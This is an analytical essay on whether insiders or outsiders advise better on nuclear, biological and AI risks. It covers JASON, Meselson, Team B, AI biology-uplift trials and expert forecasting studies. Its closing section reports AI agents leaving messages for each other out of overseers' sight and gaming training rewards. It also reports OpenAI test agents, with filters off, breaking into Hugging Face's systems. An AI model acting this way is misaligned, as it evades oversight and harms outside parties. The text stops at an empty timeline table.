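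JASON now has about 70 members and meets at least four times a year, according to Washington Headquarters Services' *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a government notice of May 2026. MITRE, a research non-profit, has managed the group under a contract that was due to expire on 27 August 2026. The agency sought a manager for the follow-on contract, considering only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres to keep the research unbiased. HigherGov, a database of public contracts, lists a one-year order for JASON's support from March 2026, worth up to $7.0 million.

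A recent study shows how much control a sponsor still has. Congress asked JASON how quickly plutonium pits, the cores of American warheads, are ageing, which matters because the NNSA is spending heavily to make new ones. The summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports slow changes that "do not call into question present weapons performance". It also recommends building the capacity to make pits in case problems appear later.

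Both sides of the argument over new pits can cite parts of the new JASON study. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) cites it against the NNSA's plans to speed up production. The NNSA can cite its recommendation to build capacity. The NNSA can also cite a two-page JASON assessment from 2019 that called for the country to resume production "expeditiously", according to *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026). JASON finished the new study in March. The NNSA at first withheld even the unclassified summary, then released it on 7 August but withheld the full report.

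## What do biological weapons and intelligence add, and does the record carry over to AI?

The nuclear record comes from one kind of weapon and mostly from one country. The records on biological weapons and intelligence estimates show how well outside advisers did on questions that satellite photographs could not settle, such as what went on inside a laboratory or what a rival government wanted.

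### Meselson and the cheap weapon

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for showing how DNA copies itself, began working on biological weapons by accident. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled that the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him in the summer of 1963 to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about the subject and asked to look at chemical and biological weapons instead. With a top-secret clearance, he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's centre for biological weapons, where a colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores and said they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs.

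Meselson thought the low price of biological weapons was the best possible reason to stop developing them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from pioneering a weapon that anyone could buy. He learned from a practitioner that the weapons were cheap, but the rest of his argument was reasoning about other governments, which weapons work did not teach. Meselson had never made a weapon, so he counts here as a civilian analyst, though he knew enough biology to understand what he was shown.

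The argument made no progress for several years. Then Richard Nixon chose Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, as his national security adviser, and Kissinger asked Meselson for papers. A formal government review began in May 1969. That July Meselson co-chaired a meeting of 29 people, including biologists, lawyers and disarmament specialists. Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, wrote to Kissinger afterwards that the group thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent. On 25 November Nixon renounced the weapons and ordered the stocks destroyed.

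Meselson was one influence among several. The Joint Chiefs, the president's science advisers and the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office also gave their views, and a case study summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that secret field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a huge scale, and suggests that Nixon wanted to persuade poorer countries that such weapons were not worth having. If so, he acted on an argument much like Meselson's while giving the public a misleading account of the weapons.

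Kissinger valued Meselson's help partly for political reasons. In a telephone transcript filed with Slater's letter, he told Meselson that his paper had been useful because it showed people inside and outside the government working together, and that working quietly had made it hard to mobilise objections.

The politics mattered even more in the next decision, on toxins, which are poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes make too. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to use them. Meselson wrote a paper on why the United States should give them up, with calculations about artillery shells and how toxins pass through skin. He also borrowed a question from a newspaper editorial: how could a president renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism? Nixon gave up toxins in February 1970. According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that only the section on the president's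 credibility had mattered. Statecraft published this recollection more than fifty years after the event, but it is plausible.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. This was a serious failure of the treaty, but it did not refute Meselson's argument, which did not depend on Soviet honesty.

### The anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory there. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

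Meselson advised the CIA on the outbreak in 1980 and was sceptical of the laboratory theory. Cases had kept appearing for weeks, which seemed too long for a single release, and infected meat did cause outbreaks in the region. He asked to visit the city, but the Soviet authorities did not let him. In 1988 he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States to present their account, and he said publicly that he found it plausible.

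He was wrong. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he finally got to Sverdlovsk with a team that included a pathologist, a veterinary scientist and his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin. Guillemin interviewed the families of the dead to find out where each victim had lived and worked. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples from the authorities, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. When the team mapped where the victims had been during the day, most of the locations fell in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. In 1994 the team published its conclusion in the journal *Science* that the laboratory had released the spores. The people who fell ill late had inhaled spores weeks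 earlier.

Meselson's knowledge of biology did not prevent this mistake, and it may have made him too confident that a coherent medical story was true. The Soviet government had chosen which doctors and documents he saw. Abramova and Grinberg had known much more since 1979, but could not safely say so. To his credit, Meselson kept asking for access and published the evidence against his earlier view.

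The American agencies were right about the source, although some of their estimates of how much anthrax had escaped ran to kilograms. Meselson's team thought less than a gram could have been enough.

In another dispute of the 1980s, Meselson seems to have been right and the American government wrong. Officials accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" to its allies in South-East Asia. Meselson and his colleagues studied the yellow spots and concluded that they were bee droppings. Someone who judged Meselson only by his record on yellow rain would have trusted him too much on Sverdlovsk.

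### Team B

The practitioners in this case were the CIA analysts who worked with the secret data every day and wrote the agency's estimates of Soviet forces. American forecasters overstated Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, then understated the build-up that followed in the 1960s. Wohlstetter and other critics thought the estimates still understated the Soviet threat. In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush agreed to let outsiders see the data and write competing estimates.

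Three outside teams took part. One studied missile accuracy, another low-altitude air defence, and the third what Soviet leaders were trying to achieve. "Team B" usually refers to the third. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led that team, and its members and advisers included retired generals and former officials such as Paul Nitze. According to the team's own report, the organisers had chosen people known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

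Team B argued that the CIA counted weapons carefully but paid too little attention to Soviet writing about war and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Team B believed those leaders wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It also made some claims that were easier to check, including that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual figure was about 235.

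Its reasoning about submarines was worse. The team found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting American submarines without listening for them. It thought the absence of such a system was hard to explain, and suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one already. A failed search should normally make something seem less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think there is an even chance that the system exists, and that they would miss it half the time if it did. After they have looked and found nothing, the chance that it exists should fall to:

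(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.33

In 1989 a CIA review found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast Soviet nuclear forces were being modernised. So Team B had been pushing estimates upwards when they were already too high. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and diplomat who had once written estimates for the CIA, concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong.

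Pipes continued to defend the report, and he was partly right about Soviet military thinking. In interviews after the Cold War, former Soviet officers confirmed that they had made serious plans for fighting a nuclear war. But they also said their leaders understood how devastating it would be and wanted to avoid it.

Asking outsiders to challenge the CIA was reasonable, and giving them the secret data was better than asking them to guess. The mistake was choosing the challengers for their conclusions and appointing nobody to argue the other side. The secret data did little to correct them, because almost any Soviet weapon could fit a theory about Soviet aims. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the map of victims could have contradicted the theory that the outbreak came from a laboratory, but it was consistent with it.

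### Skill that threat assessments leave out

Assessments of biological weapons often start with what an attacker could buy or read. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), argued that this approach leaves out tacit knowledge. Analysts without laboratory experience tend to read a published method as a recipe, so they overestimate how easily someone else could repeat it.

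One of Vogel's cases was the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus, which American scientists announced in 2002. Many commentators took it as proof that terrorists could soon do the same. Vogel talked to scientists who knew the work and found that even experienced people had trouble reliably preparing one of the materials it required.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former weapons scientists. When the Soviet Union set up anthrax production at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the new plant received the written procedures but still needed years of work and experienced staff from older sites. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to use anthrax killed nobody. She blamed poor management and secrecy within these organisations as well as a lack of skill.

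Neither Vogel nor Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had made a biological weapon. Like the researchers who interviewed the neonatal nurses, they learned about the practical difficulties by asking people who had done the work.

Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is biased, since they might never have heard of a secret programme that succeeded easily. It also predates AI models that can answer a beginner's questions at the bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes a recent analysis in which researchers argue that people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge. The researchers found that current models could give accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably reply that accurate guidance was never the hard part. Finding out who is right requires testing beginners in a laboratory.

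### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a study in the summer of 2025, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

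The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence had three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic code. The assessors did not know which group had made each sample.

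Four people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Results on the separate tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed significance. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps.

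Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If a beginner with the internet had a 20 per cent chance of completing a task, AI might therefore lower that chance to 15 per cent or raise it to 52 per cent, and a government would respond very differently to those two figures.

The trial was too small to rule out a large effect on the core sequence. Its planners had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the sequence, but few did. Outside forecasters had also been too optimistic. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

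The results only partly fit Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. But more than half of the internet group learned cell culture without a teacher, although experts had expected it to be hard for the same reasons Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gave. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. These errors involved knowledge that can be written down, and newer models may make fewer of them.

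The age of the models is a serious limitation. Most of the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The participants also had only four hours of training in how to use AI. For both reasons, the trial could understate the danger. It could also overstate the danger, because it left out some of what a real attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

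Tests that don't need a laboratory are quicker, and developers can run them on newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which beginners using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, though all the tasks were done on a computer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. The trial is weak evidence for that because it was small and compared the models only with each other, so both might have helped a great deal. The company also acknowledged that the trial could not measure tacit knowledge, and it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

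### Where the comparison with AI holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and offers warnings. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A plan for AI that locked in one country's advantage could fail for the same reason. Hatz also reports the objection that history happened only once, so nobody can tell which parts of it were inevitable.

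The most important difference for advice is probably who builds the technology. The American government owned its nuclear weapons and paid the people who designed them, so it could ask them what it needed to know. Private companies build frontier AI, so a government that wants a practitioner's view of a frontier model must usually ask a company it might need to regulate, or someone the company has given access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that several of the more than 60 specialists at a meeting that February thought talk of a new Manhattan Project obscured this difference.

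The specialists also said that policymakers often know too little about the models to write precise rules for them, and that AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations to foresee how their systems would behave in a crisis. An engineer who understands a model well may be as new to a missile command centre as Meselson was to Fort Detrick.

Secrecy also works differently for AI. A clearance got Meselson into the anthrax building and Team B into the CIA's files because the government that wanted their advice also owned the secrets. A clearance does not entitle anyone to see an AI company's training records or unreleased models. But anyone can try the models that companies sell, while independent analysts in the 1950s could not test a warhead.

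Verification may need practitioners more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors used neutron measurements to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked alike, only one of which was banned by treaty. AI has no comparable measurement that all experts would accept, so they want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control research. This is a good argument for involving researchers in designing inspections, but a weaker one for letting them decide what a treaty should allow. The physicists who worked on the test ban could not settle that question by measurement either. Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose concentrating on counting chips, which are physical objects.

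AI also changes faster than the advice about it. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while Hong's trial was running, and the trial's results appeared six months after it ended. Hatz suggests that even the most relevant historical comparison may change before researchers finish studying it.

Unlike nuclear strategists, advisers on AI can correct their beliefs about the technology's ordinary failures, because people use AI every day and those failures are easy to observe. But specialists at the February meeting called the models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so good behaviour in an office is weak evidence about behaviour in a war. Everyday use also reveals little about a rare attack by a skilled group or a loss of control that has not happened yet.

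There is also no agreed account of the danger from AI. After Hiroshima, nobody needed an expert to explain that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst who wrote an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting, thinks AI may never have such a moment and that its effects could spread gradually, as electricity's did.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about even the basic source of danger. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match people across most kinds of valuable work. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which governments misjudge how close their rivals are to building it, and suggests that a faster, more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the race is the danger because it leads companies and countries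 to neglect safety. James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive and is more concerned that small groups will acquire weapons of mass destruction. A government that put any one of them in charge of a panel would largely determine the advice it received, much as the organisers of Team B did.

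## Who has judged AI better so far, insiders or outsiders?

The cleanest test would be to ask frontier engineers and think-tank analysts the same questions and score their answers later. The published studies only approximate this. Most compare specialists with generalists, and the specialists are usually a mix of academics, policy researchers and company staff. "Expert" therefore means something slightly different in each study, and seldom means someone who builds frontier models.

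### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had done unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, on questions that came due within about two years. Analysts identified experts in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons by their publications and work history. Both engineers and people who had only written about AI risk could qualify as AI experts.

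Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasons. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. They could not reward anyone for correctly forecasting extinction, so they also paid participants for predicting other participants' answers.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. They differed most over AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives a median forecast for extinction caused by AI of 3 per cent among experts, about eight times the 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts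 of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of argument.

The people who best predicted the other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Predicting those answers well may be a sign of good judgement, but people with ordinary opinions also tend to be good at guessing what others think.

There are reasons to distrust the experts' figure in particular. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists rank AI among the gravest dangers. A reader of the institute's announcement also pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unrepresentative of their fields.

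Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people asked for odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people asked for percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. The tournament did not measure the size of the effect. A figure such as 3 per cent may be partly a result of asking for a percentage.

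### How the forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Three of these benchmarks were sets of questions, and the fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

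| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. One way to measure the experts' advantage is to divide their probability by the superforecasters' on each question, which gives ratios between about 2 and 4. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

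2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better if the results had been independent, but the same advances in language models drove all of them. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. That is useful evidence, but the experts could easily have been lucky.

The climate questions suggest another explanation. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists, and AI happened to be the field where progress was fast. A government that hears an AI engineer predict rapid advances should perhaps ask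 how often engineers in other fields have predicted rapid advances in their own.

Across all the questions, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, neither group did better than two very simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the institute found no evidence that even the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

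The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists and superforecasters. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These experts had seen three more years of rapid advances than the tournament's participants, yet they too seem to have underestimated progress. The panel's long-range questions are still unresolved, so its results cannot yet show which kind of adviser does better on them.

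### Virology on paper and at the bench

For another study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about deliberate or accidental human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the annual chance of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's makers worked with 57 virologists to write its 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

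Most participants in both groups expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Further testing with SecureBio, one of the test's makers, indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By their own reasoning, the experts should already have put the risk at 1.5 per cent, five times their estimate of the current risk. The generalists made the same mistake, so specialising in virology can't have caused it.

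The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts in biosecurity or virology to predict the results of a trial in which 153 beginners tried laboratory tasks with and without AI. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate. Most participants in the forecasting study then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028.

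The risk estimates from these two studies are hard to reconcile. In the earlier study, participants put the risk five times as high given a high score on a written test. In the later one, participants put it only twice as high given a repeat of the trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful. Practical success ought to count for more than a test score. The studies had different participants and starting points, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but neither group seems to have had a settled idea of how a capability could lead to an epidemic.

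### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, ran an experiment on how quickly software developers work, something practitioners ought to know well about themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

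The developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 per cent. Machine learning experts predicted a cut of 38 per cent, and economists 39 per cent. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut the time by 20 per cent.

Hands-on knowledge helped a little, since the developers' forecast was less wrong than those of the two outside groups. But the developers still had the direction wrong, and doing the work did not correct them. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition explain why. Developers see at once whether a program runs, but they never see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they get no feedback on the question METR asked. An engineer who reports that a model has doubled a laboratory's output may be making the same error in good faith.

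This result is also a poor guide to later tools. METR repeated the experiment with newer ones and published the results in February 2026. Ten developers from the original group now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took about 4 per cent less, though the margin of error for both estimates included a slight slowdown. METR thought the estimates probably understated the gain. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers had left some tasks out of the experiment because they did not want to do them without AI, and these may well have been the tasks where it helped most. The developers' original forecast of a 24 per cent saving might therefore have been about right for the newer tools, which did not exist when they made it.

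People underestimated how quickly AI would pass benchmark tests, but in trials the AI of 2025 helped beginners in a laboratory and experts at a computer less than people had expected. This is a reason for caution about using test scores to estimate danger, because an attacker also has to do practical work.

### A detailed forecast and a shifting survey

Practitioners and civilians sometimes forecast together. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, not on training models. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer. Judged by hands-on work, the team was largely civilian, though it had an insider's contacts.

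In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. On the things it could measure, progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. An advance that the scenario expected to take six months would at that rate take a little over nine:

6 / 0.65 ≈ 9.2

Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule, although its authors graded them themselves and some of the grades could have gone either way. Many readers had thought the forecast wild, but it was too fast by only about half, while both groups in the tournament had given the olympiad gold a chance of less than one in ten. The scenario's authors had a great advantage because they wrote nearly three years after the tournament and were looking only months ahead, so the comparison can't show that they were better forecasters.

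Researchers who publish on AI have not held steady views either. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences, many of whom may never have worked on a frontier model. It asks them when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The thirteen-year shift between the last two surveys was plainly a response to events the researchers had not foreseen.

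Wording changed the answer even more. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated*, an essay on estimates of existential risk, notes that the same 2023 survey gave a date of 2116 for the full automation of human labour, 69 years after its date for machines being able to do every job. Laws or habit could cause some delay, but 69 years is hard to believe when the machines are already cheaper. The essay concludes that the respondents weren't thinking carefully, which seems fair, though many may never have needed to think about either question before.

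### What a Delphi panel can establish

Delphi is a method for combining expert judgements without letting confident or senior participants dominate. Each participant answers a questionnaire anonymously and gives reasons. The organisers return a summary of everyone's answers and arguments, participants revise their answers, and the process repeats.

The method came from RAND. In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an exercise in which seven experts, four of them economists, estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds and some corrections, the range was 167 to 360, but no one could check whether the true number lay within it.

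Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through an email database, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. The panel's answers are therefore mainly evidence of what civilians and academic researchers think.

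The participants went through three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them finished. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures was 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. The estimate was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The two highest estimates fell to about 12 per cent when the panel assumed practical, affordable countermeasures.

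These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, but the definitions differ enormously. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier forecasts of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030 for a disaster that kills some 800 million people. A cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The two studies also combined answers differently. The Delphi figures are means, while the tournament's are medians. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 40 per cent. The median is 5 per cent, but the mean is

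(1 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 40) / 5 = 13.6

Neither is wrong, but the mean gives more weight to the panel's most worried members, and someone who hears only "experts say 14 per cent" won't know that most of these five gave a figure far from 14.

The choice of experts probably pushed the estimates up. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are likely to worry about it more than their colleagues. Participants also rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Specialists may think their own subject especially dangerous. When everyone could choose three top concerns from the full list, no risk got votes from more than 27 per cent. But specialists don't always rank their own subject higher than the whole group does. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote and twentieth in the specialists' ratings of severity.

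Large numbers do not cure this kind of bias. Suppose that all the experts have errors of the same typical size. If the errors are independent, averaging 272 answers shrinks the typical error to about 6 per cent of one expert's:

1 / √272 ≈ 0.06

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, because the experts read the same papers and move in the same circles, the average still carries about 71 per cent of a single expert's error:

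√(0.5 + 0.5/272) ≈ 0.71

Adding another thousand similar experts would barely change that. Delphi can even raise the correlation, since each participant sees what the others said. It is good at removing disagreement caused by misunderstanding a question, and the reasons people give are often more useful than their numbers. Agreement at the end can mean either that the arguments persuaded the panel or that the minority gave in from fatigue.

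Saeri and colleagues report that the panel differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were, and they set no threshold for consensus on severity. The panel came closest to agreement on who was most exposed to AI risks and who was most responsible for dealing with them. It named developers and governments as the most responsible.

### Familiarity with the arguments

One possible reason for this disagreement is that some AI experts have not encountered the arguments for serious risk. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and resist shutdown. The participants least worried about catastrophe also tended to be the least familiar with such concepts. Even so, 78 per cent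 of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The survey can't establish that the sceptics would change their minds if they read more, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and those who find the arguments weak may stop early. Similarly, a survey of theologians would presumably find them very familiar with arguments for the existence of God. But Field's result casts doubt on appeals to "AI experts" in general, since someone can be excellent at training models and never have considered how a model might resist its operators.

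*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and gave them each other's arguments. The concerned side, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Most of the gap remained after weeks of reading and discussion, so ignorance of the other side's case cannot have been its main cause.

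### Why good scores do not settle the argument about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between the tournament participants' accuracy so far on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. The most accurate quarter did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the rest.

Other skilled forecasters don't settle the question either. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record. Thirteen of its members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, assuming no other AI catastrophe happened first. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity at about 2 per cent. The two questions differ, since a takeover need not kill anyone, but wording alone seems unlikely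 to explain so large a gap between skilled forecasters.

The tournament results also suggest why scores help so little. The participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions. If two people expect the same things to happen over the next few years, nothing that happens in those years can show which of them is right about 2100. Even where their predictions differ, a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence of who is right.

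For capability forecasts, the scores still suggest that a government should take specialists' dates seriously, check them against the trend, and prepare for a new capability to arrive earlier than the median adviser expects. A trial is better evidence than more opinions on whether the capability will change what people can actually do, though it will need repeating as the models improve. Whether the capability leads to a catastrophe also depends on who wants to misuse it, how well safeguards hold and what governments do in time, and no group of advisers has yet been scored on those questions.

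## What speaks for and against relying on the developers' own people?

Forecasters outside the AI companies work mostly from what the companies publish, while the staff also know about recent findings that have not been published. In May 2026, for example, a team inside OpenAI noticed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) were leaving messages for each other where nobody had intended them to. Outside forecasters could not have taken this into account until August, when OpenAI made it public.

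### What staff can see

The best argument for asking the developers' own people is that they see things outsiders usually can't:

- They work with unreleased models. The model most responsible for OpenAI's worst incident of 2026 was a research prototype that the company never planned to sell.
- They know how the training went. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for using methods nobody intended, which can make a model more likely to do so again. An outsider who tests the finished model might notice the habit but could only guess where it came from.
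- They know what the company uses its models for internally, and with what permissions.
- They can read the logs, including the reasoning an agent writes out as it works.
- They hear about near misses, which a company has little reason to announce.

Outsiders may get some of this information later if the company agrees. But someone has to decide whether to stop a test while it is running, and usually only the company's staff know enough to do that.

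### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. OpenAI wanted to know how good two of its models were at attacking software, so it gave them a set of problems called ExploitGym and switched off the filters that normally block such work. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

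| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
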